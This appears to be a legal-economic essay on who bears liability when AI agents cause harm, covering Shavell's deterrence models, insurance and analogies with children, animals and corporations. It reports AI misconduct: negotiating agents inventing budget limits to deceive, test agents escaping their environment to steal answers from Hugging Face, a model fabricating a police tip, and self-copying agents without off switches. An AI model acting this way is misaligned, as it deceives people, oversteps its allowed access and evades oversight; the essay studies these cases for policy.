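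On this approach, a system's autonomy strengthens the case against the company that uses it. Matthias thought a company should not be blamed if it cannot predict what its machine will do. Agency law, by contrast, has long held employers responsible for employees who act unexpectedly, partly because the employer, unlike the victim, chose to delegate. California adopted a similar rule for AI in AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

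Gervais and Nay also ran experiments on what users of AI agents can expect. In one, AI agents negotiated contracts with each other in 100 sessions and reached agreement every time. Nobody had told the agents to lie, but they invented budget ceilings and cited cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

The results matter for criminal law because recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that deploys a negotiating agent today cannot easily claim it did not know the agent might deceive people. Nor can it safely avoid finding out, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislators could also make it an offence to expose people to an unjustifiable risk by deploying a poorly controlled system, even if no one is hurt, though they still want criminal law to be a last resort. In *The Law of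 AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose objective standards, which would avoid the question of intention.

The comparison with employees is imperfect, and the difference supports premise 2. When a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the patient can sue the hospital, and the nurse may also lose her licence. The nurse is best placed to notice the error in time, and she has her own reasons to be careful. If software chooses the drug, attribution keeps the hospital liable but does not replace the nurse's fear of losing her licence.

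Giving AI systems legal personhood could make it harder to hold people and companies responsible. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" in 2017. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that this kind of legal personality can be used to obscure responsibility as well as to clarify it. For example, a company could present its riskiest system as a separate legal person and tell victims to sue the system instead of the company.

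### Three kinds of deployment

Whether attribution works depends on who is behind the system. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, sorts AI agents into three categories: those built and deployed by one firm, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those whose developer and deployer nobody can identify.

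She points out that the law has recognized nonhuman persons for about two thousand years. Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but each has acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents can act without such a person.

The first category is the easiest for courts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen observe in their essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026) that Hugging Face would have had an obvious company to sue, because OpenAI had both built the agents and set them to work.

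### The false tip in Philadelphia

A smaller incident that month shows that an obvious defendant is not always enough. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated exercise in which it had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com to say that it might have information about one of the murders listed there. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* that the tip was a made-up eyewitness account.

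A person who did this could have committed a crime. Section 4906 of Pennsylvania's Crimes Code makes it a third-degree misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know you have none. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $2,500 fine. Lying to implicate someone else is a second-degree misdemeanour, with a maximum of two years in prison. The police would probably not have pursued the sender of a single bad tip, especially since they had marked this one as spam.

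The company's position was different because the offence requires knowledge, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip when the model sent it. A prosecutor could attribute the act of submitting the form to Anthropic, but would still have to show that the company knew the tip was false. Unless a court counted whatever the model "knew" as the company's knowledge, nobody had committed the crime.

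Anthropic did suffer some consequences. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quoted their remark about "real victims, grieving families" in its headline. In its report on 9 October, Anthropic called the impact of this and similar incidents minimal, but it voluntarily made a substantial correction by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

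On Kiener's test, Anthropic clearly owed the police and the victim's family an explanation, since it had caused the false report and had a duty to keep its experiments from interfering with a murder inquiry. But the police had no reason to question Anthropic until they knew where the tip had come from. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip.

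Present law therefore offered no criminal penalty that fitted what happened, but nothing about AI prevents a legislature from creating one. It could fine companies whose unsupervised agents send false information to public bodies, whether or not anyone knew, and set a deadline for reporting such incidents. If Anthropic ran its models on live websites again without better safeguards, it would also be much easier to call the decision reckless, because the company now knows that its models sometimes submit forms when they should stop first. Anderson reports that one had done this on another government website.

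### Separate developers and deployers

When different companies build and use a system, each can try to blame the other. NYU Stern's *Do you know who pays if your AI agent goes rogue* predicts that the next case like Hugging Face's will probably involve a company that did not help develop the agent. A bank, for example, might license a model that a second company had integrated into its systems, and run it on a third company's infrastructure. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited in the article, 84 per cent of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their AI agents' behaviour or access controls, and only about one in five kept an up-to-date inventory of its agents.

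Courts have begun to decide such questions, sometimes on technical grounds. Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity, whose AI assistant visited Amazon's site on behalf of users, but a federal appeals court vacated it in August 2026. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, the court regarded the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon's servers because the assistant ran through the browser on the user's own computer. The ruling concerned access to computers, not injury, but if courts reasoned the same way about injury, a developer could shift responsibility to its customers by changing where its software runs.

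Holding users liable makes sense when they can understand the risk. An article on Lawfare gives the example of someone who replaces their lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. It argues that users should be more accountable the better able they are to make an informed decision. It also argues that shifting responsibility from the developer to the user is illogical for something as complex as an autonomous vehicle.

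Sharing liability among everyone involved can leave nobody with enough reason to act. Suppose any one of five companies could spend $30,000 on a safeguard that would prevent an expected $100,000 of harm. If a court will divide the damages equally, the safeguard saves each company only $20,000, so none of them buys it. Making one company liable for the full amount would give it a reason to buy the safeguard, if it can pay the damages.

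Responsibility is even harder to trace through longer chains. Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent with a developer, a deployer and a user, although companies now combine specialised agents from several providers. She wants legislators to require records that would let investigators trace an action through the chain. Without such records, investigators can know which companies were involved and still be unable to identify the culprit, as in the chewing gum example.

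### Agents with no owner to find

Rajagopalan applies five legal doctrines to her third category, and all fail because there is no one to hold responsible. Agency law needs a principal, products liability needs a seller, enterprise liability needs a business, and negligence needs someone who failed to take care. Strict liability does not require fault, but it still needs someone to pay.

An agent can end up in this category in several ways. Its owner may die, disappear or live beyond the reach of foreign courts, in a country such as North Korea. It may be the last in a long series of agents that created one another, or run on a model that several people have modified and merged. Some people release agents deliberately. Pearson notes that people can already use existing platforms to create agents that keep no activity logs, have no off switch and can copy themselves when someone tries to stop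 them. The algorithmic corporations that Arbel and colleagues propose would not solve this problem, because each would need an identifiable human owner.

Rajagopalan proposes making such agents difficult to run. Borrowing from the rules for ships, aircraft and drones, she would require agents to have a registered identity, a responsible person, financial backing and a way to be suspended. Providers could treat an unregistered agent like a stateless ship and refuse to serve it. Pearson thinks this would mainly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding, since others could use stolen credentials or privately owned hardware. Registration could still make operating outside the law more expensive.

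Premise 2 is true of this third category almost by definition. When the developer and deployer are separate but known, it is true only if the law doesn't settle who must pay or investigators can't trace what happened. When one firm builds and runs the system, it is mostly false, provided that suitable penalties exist and the firm can afford them. Even then, victims who want an individual punished may find that no individual was at fault.

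Anonymous agents complicate the argument for a safety margin. A regulator can impose a stricter margin only on someone who applies for permission, and a person who releases an anonymous agent will not apply. The margin is easiest to enforce against large, identifiable companies, which are also the easiest to punish.

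## Deterrence: when safety rules must do the work of penalties

Economists who study accidents have long asked when a rule set in advance should replace a penalty imposed afterwards. Their work provides the strongest argument for a safety margin because it yields a figure for how strict the rule should be. The central model comes from Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, was writing about factories, dams and drivers, but the same reasoning applies to a company that releases an AI system.

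### Care, harm and the chance of a lawsuit

In the model, a person or firm carries on a risky activity and can spend money on care, such as better brakes or more testing. Spending *x* brings the probability of an accident down to *p(x)*, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm worth *h*. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p(x)* · *h*

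At the best level of care, the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

The firm has a different sum in mind. Victims may not sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source, so the firm expects a lawsuit only with probability *q*. A court also cannot collect more than the firm's assets, *y*. The firm therefore minimises

*x* + *p(x)* · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) means whichever of the two is smaller. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two sums are identical, and the threat of damages produces the right amount of care without any safety rule. If victims sue only half the time, the firm treats every $100 of harm as if it were $50, and spends too little.

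A person or firm that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause is "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats liability of $100,000 exactly like liability of $30,000. Such people take too little care and are too willing to take up dangerous activities. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

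An advance requirement avoids both weaknesses because every firm must spend at least a set amount on care before it begins, whether or not victims would sue or the firm could pay for the harm. But the regulator knows less about the risks than the firms do. In Shavell's model, it knows the range of harms that firms might cause but not how much each firm would cause, so it has to set one rule for all of them. That rule requires too much care from the safest firms and too little from the most dangerous. Liability does better here because each firm knows its own risk and adjusts its care to match.

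### A worked example

The function *p(x)* = e^(−*x*/10) reproduces Shavell's figures, where *p(x)* is the probability that a firm causes harm if it spends *x* dollars on precautions. The harm *h* that a firm would cause is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000, so the average is $55,000. The sum of spending and expected harm is lowest when a firm spends 10 · ln(*h*/10) dollars, which is $86.12 for a firm that would cause the average harm. If there were no liability, the regulator should require every firm to spend $86.12, because the best single rule is the one that suits the average firm.

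A firm facing liability chooses to spend 10 · ln(*q* · min(*h*, *y*)/10) dollars, and spends more only if the rule requires it. Shavell works out the best rule for three combinations of assets and lawsuits.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best required spending | Accident probability at that spending | Firms that the rule affects | Spending by a firm that would cause $55,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
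| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | 1 in 1,100 | Those with harm under about $13,000 | $85 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | 1 in 2,000 | Those with harm under about $31,000 | $82 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | 1 in 5,500 | All | $86.12 |

The first two rules are lower than $86.12 because the regulator can ignore firms that already spend more than the rule requires for fear of damages, and set the rule for the rest. When assets are $80,000 and a lawsuit is 90 per cent likely, the rest are the firms that would cause $10,000, $11,000 or $12,000 of harm. Their average is $11,000, and the best spending for a firm that would cause that much harm is $70. In the second case, the rule affects firms that would cause up to $30,000 of harm. Their average is $20,000, so the best spending rises to $76. In the third case, fear of damages would not make any firm spend more than about $80. Lowering the rule because of such a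 weak threat would add more in accident costs than it saved in spending on care, so the regulator should set the rule as though liability did not exist.

Weaker sanctions therefore justify a stricter rule, as the argument for a safety margin holds. But the required spending on care stops rising at $86.12. Even if nobody could sue, a regulator that demanded $100 would make firms spend more on care than it saved in harm.

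The table also shows that firms under a lax rule need not be careless. In the first case, a firm that would cause $55,000 of harm is required to spend only $70 but spends $85, which brings its accident probability to about 1 in 4,950. A similar firm that nobody can sue must spend $86.12. The second firm's rule is five times as strict, since it allows one accident in 5,500 rather than one in 1,100, but its accident probability is only 10 per cent lower than the first firm's.

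Similarly, learner drivers need to show only basic competence, partly because the threat of later sanctions helps keep them careful. Shavell's model supports giving a driverless car a much harder entrance test than a learner gets, but it gives little support for requiring the car to be much safer than people who drive under that threat.

### Whose care the rule has to replace

The companies behind a self-driving system, not the system itself, decide how much to spend on care. The developer decides how long to test it and which sensors to fit, and the deployer decides where to run it and how many people should watch over it. In the model, *y* therefore stands for those companies' assets, and *q* for the chance that a victim can identify them and win. Whether the software responds to threats matters only if it controls the spending. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of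 Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) similarly argues that when every car drives itself, the fault of drivers will no longer matter and manufacturers will determine how safe vehicles are.

The margin should therefore depend on a firm's assets and on how easily harm can be traced to it. A wealthy company with its name on the side of the car resembles the first row of the table. A start-up with few assets, or a firm whose AI agents do harm that is hard to trace, is closer to the third row and should face a stricter requirement, even if it uses the same software. The same would apply to a business with no money that doesn't use AI, so the model gives no reason to be stricter with a machine as such.

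A large developer may be easier to deter with money than the motorist it replaces, because many car companies could pay for a lifetime of care for someone they paralysed and few motorists could. But a motorist can also lose their licence or go to jail, and those threats work even on people with no assets.

Software's scale is a better reason for stricter safety margins than its lack of fear of punishment, because one improvement can reach every car in a fleet. Suppose that in the example the same spending on care protected 1,000 identical cars, each of which would cause $55,000 of harm in an accident. The best total spending would rise from $86 to $155, or about 16 cents a car, and the accident probability for each car would fall to 1 in 5.5 million. Real engineering won't follow this formula exactly, but society should still ask for more safety when it costs less per car, even if the developer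 is easy to punish.

Firms' ignorance of a danger is another reason for stricter rules, and people can confuse it with weak sanctions. Shavell extends his example to cover a danger that the regulator understands better than the firms do. Firms have $80,000 and face a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit, as in the first row, and they expect the hidden danger to add $10,000 to the harm. If they are right, the best rule is still $70. If the true figure is $20,000, the rule should rise to $81, and if it is zero there should be no rule. A regulator that knew users had underestimated a flaw in a type of AI model would have this reason to be stricter, even if those users were easy to sue. With AI, though, the developer often knows more than the regulator because it holds the test results. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell lists four factors that should decide between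 liability and rules: differences in knowledge, firms that can't pay, victims who don't sue, and administrative cost. Administrative cost favours liability because courts act only after someone has come to harm, while a regulator has to check everybody.

### When nobody knows what courts will require

Even a rich company that victims are sure to sue may take too little care if it can't tell what a court will count as careful. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if its care fell below the court's standard. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) examines a firm that has to guess this standard. The firm chooses the level of care, *x*, that minimises the sum of its spending on care and the expected harm multiplied by *R(x)*, the probability that a court will find that care inadequate.

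Uncertainty about the legal standard can lead the firm to spend too much on care or too little. If the firm knows the standard almost exactly, a little extra care makes it nearly certain to escape liability, so it spends slightly more than it should. If the standard could be almost anything, a little extra care hardly changes its chances in court, and it may escape liability even if it is careless, so it spends too little. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of a familiar harm with a settled standard, and genetic engineering, in 1987, as a new technology without one. AI agents are in much the same position today.

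A minimum safety rule helps in the second situation, because it makes firms that would have been careless spend more. It does harm in the first, where firms already spend too much. Kolstad and colleagues also prove that when a safety rule works alongside liability, the regulator should generally set it below the level of care that is best for society. The rule should equal that level only when a firm taking that much care has no chance of being held liable, as when there is no liability at all. Shavell reaches a similar result by modeling firms that can't pay damages. The agreement matters because the two models assume different defects in the courts, and in neither is the best rule above the social optimum.

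A modest rule can sometimes have a larger effect than it appears to. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, point out that a firm with few assets may have to choose between complying fully with the negligence standard and falling far below it. Being slightly careless is the worst option, because the firm pays for most of the precautions and is still liable.

The earlier formula shows how this works. Suppose a firm would cause $55,000 of harm, owns only $20,000 and is certain to be sued. If it spends $86.12 on care, the court finds that it took proper care and it owes nothing. If it spends $76, it faces expected damages of $10, for a total of $86, which is slightly cheaper. If a regulator requires it to spend at least $78, spending exactly that leaves expected damages of $8.19, for a total of $86.19, so the firm does better to spend $86.12. A requirement well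 below the proper level of care therefore leads the firm to take proper care, because it removes the cheaper option.

This only works if the firm has enough assets for the threat of damages to deter it, and if the court knows what proper care is. With a new kind of AI system, the court may well not know. Where both conditions hold, regulators can leave most of the deterrence to judges.

### The double-counting objection

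Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over a certain distance, and would cause 106 if victims could not sue them. The figure of 100 therefore already includes the deterrent effect of lawsuits. A driverless fleet that causes 90 deaths over the same distance has already made up for the absence of that effect. If a regulator then limits the fleet to 80 deaths because software cannot be deterred, it counts the absence of deterrence twice.

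This objection fits well with Masley's view that social punishment is only a means to better behaviour. If the behaviour is already better, the lack of punishment hardly matters.

There is good evidence that sanctions affect the human figures. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers the American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them introduced "no-fault" laws that reduced drivers' liability for accidents. It estimates that reducing liability raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent, hence the figure of 106. *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* (DeAngelo and Hansen, 2014) examines Oregon, which laid off 35 per cent of its roadway troopers in February 2003. Citations fell sharply, and injuries and deaths rose. The state made the cuts purely to save money, so a change in the danger of the roads is unlikely to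 have prompted them.

Human crash rates also reflect drivers' fear of dying in their own crashes, which would keep most of them fairly careful even if nobody ever sued or fined them. A driverless car that matches their record has made up for the absence of this fear as well as the absence of legal penalties.

The objection is correct about any margin over measured human performance, and Shavell's model supports it. In his example, the best level of care is 10 · ln(*h*/10), which depends on the harm, *h*, and not on whether anyone can sue. Weak sanctions change only how much of that care the rule has to require.

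It does not rule out a harder entrance test for AI systems than for humans, since a driving test measures how people perform before the threat of sanctions has had much chance to affect them. It is also of little use where nobody has measured the human error rate. Few public offices know how often their staff wrongly refuse an application, so nobody can show that a machine makes this mistake less often.

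The best reply to the objection is that a measured rate describes the past. It covers one version of a system, in the places where someone was counting, with the effort the company was making at the time. If any of these changes, the machine's good record may not continue, whereas a human driver faces the threat of sanctions on every later journey.

An AI system may change. If a company installs new software overnight, the old version's crash record is weak evidence about the new version.

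People may also use the system where nobody measures the harm. A car crash leaves wreckage and witnesses, but an AI agent that negotiates contracts could deceive hundreds of people before anyone noticed. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect lawbreaking by AI agents to be difficult or costly to detect after their release, especially as the agents get better at deception. They add that victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm. A human employee negotiating those contracts might hold back because she could not be sure that nobody would ever find out.

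The third reason is that the company may become less careful once it no longer needs to win permission. It can then cut the staff who monitor the cars or put off maintenance. In the third row of Shavell's table, a firm that would cause $55,000 of harm must spend $86.12 on precautions. If the regulator checked only once and then relied on the threat of damages, the firm would cut its spending to $79, and its accident probability would double from 1 in 5,500 to 1 in 2,750.

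These are real risks, but a stricter entrance test is a poor remedy for the third. If the regulator had required the firm to spend $100 at the start, the firm would still find it cheapest to spend $79 afterwards, because its spending next year depends on next year's costs and threats, not on its test result. The extra care would last only where it was built into the product, as with a better sensor that nobody will bother to remove. Otherwise the regulator has to keep checking. It can require a new test after each major update, collect accident reports, and suspend the permit if the accident rate rises.

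A margin over human performance makes sense where such checks are slow or impossible. If a system's accident rate might rise by a quarter before anyone could find out, a regulator that wants the rate never to exceed the human rate should approve the system only if it starts at four-fifths of the human rate or less. The size of the margin depends on how far the system could deteriorate unnoticed, which a company can reduce by agreeing to closer monitoring.

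### Repairing the sanction

A regulator can also strengthen the threat of damages, usually by requiring insurance. Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it voluntarily, since most of the premium would pay for harm they would otherwise leave to their victims. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have borne.

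Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows how a legal duty to insure can strengthen people's incentives to avoid causing harm. Someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm faces an expected cost of only $1,000 without insurance. With compulsory cover of $500,000, the premium is $5,000, which gives them more reason to consider whether the activity is worth the risk. If the insurer can see how careful they are and sets the premium accordingly, they also have more reason to take care, because cutting the probability of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500 rather than the $100 they would save without insurance.

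If the insurer cannot see how careful the insured person is, insurance makes matters worse, because that person pays the same premium whatever they do and the insurer pays for the accident. Shavell thinks it may then be better to admit only people who have a certain amount of their own money to lose. But requiring either insurance or assets also shuts out some people whose activities are worth the risk but who can't afford to take part, so the best minimum may be less than the full harm.

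Research on car insurance suggests that the danger is real. Cohen and Dehejia found evidence that such insurance leads to more traffic deaths by making drivers less careful. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found that states tended to have higher death rates after raising the minimum cover drivers must buy, other things being equal. Insurers cannot watch each driver, and they learn about most bad habits only when those habits lead to a claim.

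Insurers might do better with driverless cars, because the cars record what they do and insurers could make sharing those records a condition of cover. They could then raise the premium after a run of near misses, without waiting for an injury. An insurer would find it harder to judge an AI agent that does varied office work for thousands of customers, and it would have no claims history for pricing a completely new system. Compulsory insurance also only solves the problem of firms that can't pay. If half the victims never discover who harmed them, they won't make claims, and the premium will reflect only the harm to the other half.

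Even when damages equal the harm, they can deter too little if they go to the wrong party. In his paper on autonomous vehicles, Shavell considers a crash between two self-driving cars that costs each owner $25,000. Suppose each manufacturer must compensate the other car's owner and passes the expense on to its own customers as a charge per mile. Each owner then pays for $25,000 of harm through the charge and receives compensation for their own loss. Without liability, each owner would bear their own $25,000 loss. Either way, an accident costs each owner $25,000, half of the $50,000 total harm, so owners travel too much and are not willing to pay enough for safer cars.

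Shavell's solution is for manufacturers to pay the damages to the state. Each owner then bears their own loss of $25,000 and also pays for the other $25,000 through the charge per mile. Crash victims are unlikely to welcome this, though they could insure against their own losses. The proposal also applies only to crashes between cars, because when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, ordinary compensation already makes the manufacturer pay for the whole harm. But it shows that premise 4, that a stricter performance bar must make up for weak sanctions, is far from obvious, since a legislature may be able to correct the sanctions instead.

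### Agents that obey the law by design

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a different kind of advance requirement. They want the law to require AI agents that refuse illegal instructions even when nobody would find out. Their proposal concerns agents that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. They argue that, by default, some of these agents will be "AI henchmen", which serve their user loyally and break the law whenever it helps the user and the risk of getting caught is small enough. Such an agent would apply Shavell's second formula on its user's behalf, and it would take more care to avoid detection when the consequences of getting caught were likely to be serious.

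O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to a speed bump, which slows drivers down whether or not the police are watching. The comparison comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who distinguished laws that threaten penalties from designs that make the unwanted act difficult. Language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so a developer could train an agent to look up the relevant law and comply with it, without programmers having to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues also think a court would not always have to decide whether the agent had a guilty mind. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain someone's property has complied with the law against doing so, regardless of its mental states, if it has any.

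The case for strict advance requirements is strongest where sanctions are weakest, and their main example is government. They imagine a prison warden who wants to make an example of a disrespectful prisoner. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state would probably cover the damages. If an AI agent running the prison did this, he might have nobody to sue. The agent is not a legal person, the staff who withheld the medicine had been deceived, and the state may be immune. In Shavell's terms, *q*, the probability of being sued, would then be zero however wealthy the state is, and prevention would depend entirely on the advance requirement.

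O'Keefe and colleagues would allow an agent to fill such posts only if it reached a minimum score in a test of how reliably it follows the law. They are much less sure about requiring this of private companies. Requiring approval for every agent could hold back innovation and restrict people's freedom, so they also consider milder rules, such as making developers disclose which laws their agents are supposed to follow and how well the agents follow them in tests.

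The proposal addresses unmonitored uses well, because an agent with a settled habit of obeying the law would obey it even when no one was watching. But a regulator would have to infer that habit from the agent's behaviour in a test, and an agent that can deceive the police can also deceive an examiner. The proposal also serves only part of the purpose of a safety margin. A driverless car can obey every traffic law and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in the dark, so its developer would also have to meet a limit on its rate of harm.

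## How the law treats other agents that cannot be blamed

Economic models give little reason to be stricter with software just because nobody can punish it. A defender of the safety margin can instead argue that it is fair to demand better performance from an agent nobody can hold to account. If that is a general principle, the rules for children, animals and companies should reflect it, since courts cannot punish any of them as they would a competent adult.

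### Children

Ireland's Law Reform Commission cites a Canadian case in which a three-year-old took a baby out of her carriage and dragged her more than 100 feet, fracturing her skull. The judge did not think the child's act was voluntary. Older children can be liable for the harm they do, but courts compare them with an ordinary child of the same age. In the Court of Appeal's *Orchard v Lee* (2009), a 13-year-old playing tag at school ran backwards while taunting another boy, and the back of his head hit a lunchtime supervisor's face. Her injuries were quite serious, but she lost. The boy was playing as 13-year-olds do, in a place where the school allowed running, and the court thought a child would have to be careless "to a very high degree" to be liable.

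Courts expect less of children than of adults, which is the reverse of a safety margin. Part of the duty passes to whoever is in charge of the child. Lord Justice Waller remarked in the same case that parents and schools are there to control children. Under the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, a child under seven is never responsible for damage. An adult with a legal duty to supervise the child must pay for it, unless the adult supervised properly or the damage would have happened anyway. If the victim cannot get compensation from the supervisor, a court can still make the child pay as much as is fair in both sides' circumstances. A rich six-year-old might therefore have to compensate a poor neighbour, even though the child is not to blame.

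The leniency towards children has a limit. When a child does something that normally only qualified adults do, such as driving a car, American courts commonly hold the child to the adult standard of care, but not to a stricter one. A 13-year-old is no more to blame for being immature at the wheel than in a playground, but can do far more damage with a car.

### Learner drivers

Courts can punish a learner driver, but she may deserve little blame if she did her best and still drove badly. In the English case of Nettleship v Weston, a learner mounted the kerb and hit a lamp-post, breaking her instructor's kneecap. According to PolyU's summary, *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*, Lord Denning held that the civil law requires a learner to drive as carefully as anyone else, despite her inexperience. The learner had to pay half of her instructor's damages.

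Australian courts used to make an exception for a learner driver's supervisor, who could expect only the care of a reasonable beginner. The High Court of Australia's *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008) abolished it in a case where the supervising passenger's damages came to more than A$9.5 million. The exception had proved hard to apply, and four lower-court judges who tried to work out how much of the accident was due to inexperience had reached four different results. Chief Justice Gleeson reasoned that all drivers should meet one standard because the care a driver must take depends on the harm a car can do to other people on or near the road, who are vulnerable to it.

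That reasoning applies easily to driverless cars. A pedestrian is just as vulnerable whatever controls the car, so a company should not be able to excuse a crash by saying its software was new. But the reasoning supports holding driverless cars to the same standard as human drivers, and gives no reason for a higher one.

Legislators address learner drivers' lack of skill by requiring extra precautions. Under the Northern Territory rules that the High Court described, learners had to pass a test on the rules of the road, display L-plates and drive with a fully licensed person in the front passenger seat. If the learner committed an offence, the licensed person was liable as if they had been driving. California similarly requires companies to test their self-driving cars with a safety driver aboard first. In both cases, someone who can take responsibility stays in the car until the learner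 or the software has proved able to drive alone.

### Animals

The Animals Act 1971 treats the keepers of tigers and spaniels differently, although neither animal can be blamed, so blamelessness cannot be the reason for the stricter rules. The keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable for any damage it does, with a few exceptions. A species counts as dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and either a full-grown animal is likely to do severe damage unless restrained or any damage it does is likely to be severe. The keeper of a spaniel is strictly liable only if further conditions hold, usually including that the danger comes from a trait spaniels do not normally have.

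German law also distinguishes between animals by their usefulness. The keeper of a pet must pay for injuries it causes even if the keeper was careful, but a careful farmer does not have to pay for injuries caused by a cow. Neither animal can be blamed, but the law is more lenient with the farmer because the cow helps to earn a living. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to be stricter with useful machines.

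Strict liability also differs from a performance bar. It determines who pays after an animal bites someone, but it does not limit how often animals may bite. A legislature could make companies pay for any harm their AI systems cause without requiring the systems to be safer than people.

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler compares AI systems to trained dogs. The user must answer for what the dog does, unless the trainer did a bad job. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that this comparison covers only machines that somebody supervises. That may be true of Köhler's account, but the law also holds keepers liable for animals they aren't supervising, such as a tiger that attacks while its keeper is asleep.

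### Corporations

Courts convict and fine companies, though they cannot imprison them. Several scholars, including Hallevy, have cited this as a reason to think courts could punish AI systems too. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that the comparison fails because companies consist of people and act through them.

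When a court fines a company, the cost falls on its shareholders, staff and customers. Some of them, such as the cleaners, had nothing to do with the offence. This is a serious objection to corporate punishment, but the punishment also works through the people who bear the cost. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that shareholders who could lose money have a reason to put checks on the board. The legal scholar John Hasnas accepts that collective punishment deters people but objects that it is unjust. Neither argument applies to an AI system, which has no members who could suffer unfairly or press it to behave better. Bhargava and Velasquez compare punishing a driverless car for a fatal crash by infecting it with a virus to shooting arrows into the sky to punish it for a tornado.

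Bhargava and Velasquez also imagine a racist programmer who writes software for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs. The software goes on discriminating. If everyone in a racist organisation gave up their racist beliefs, they would begin to get rid of its racist policies. This is a good reason not to treat the software as if it were a company. But Bhargava and Velasquez go too far when they claim that no humans are involved in what an autonomous system does. Somebody at the bank keeps the mortgage software running, and a fine on the bank would reach people who could replace the software.

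They also reject the argument that people could do wrong with impunity by setting up companies if nobody held companies responsible, because the founders would still be to blame for doing so with that aim. This partly answers Bryson's worry that companies would use AI "persons" as shell companies, though someone would have to prove in court what the founders intended.

The law on companies is only weak evidence against a stricter safety margin for AI systems. A delivery firm cannot go to prison, yet the driving standard for its vans is no stricter than the one for private cars. But every van has a driver who can go to prison. Replacing that driver with software would remove this difference between the company's case and that of an AI system.

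A better test would be an agent that is competent at a dangerous task but very hard to punish. Foreign diplomats come fairly close. The host country generally cannot prosecute them, yet it does not require them to drive more safely than its own citizens. But it can expel them, and their own government may punish them.

Toddlers and dogs may not drive at all because they would drive terribly. A defender of the margin could cite this ban as the strictest possible bar, but the difficulty of punishing them isn't needed to explain it.

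### Liberty and objective standards

Some legal rules are lenient because they depend on what a person knew or intended. An American politician who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. In Counterman v. Colorado, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that the defendant had some understanding that his messages were threatening. Without such protection, people might not say things they have a right to say.

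Ayres and Balkin argue that the best justification for these lenient tests is human liberty, and that AI programs have no liberty to protect. A program does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit. They would therefore judge the people who design and use AI by objective standards, usually by asking whether they took reasonable care.

A newspaper columnist who falsely writes that a senator took bribes is not liable if she honestly believed it and was not reckless. If a chatbot makes the same claim, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers were careless in choosing training data, testing the model or filtering its output. The designers could be liable even if they had no idea the chatbot would mention the senator.

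Their approach would also have helped with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The criminal offence required knowledge that nobody at Anthropic seems to have had. Under an objective test, a court would instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable care to stop its model from submitting forms on real websites.

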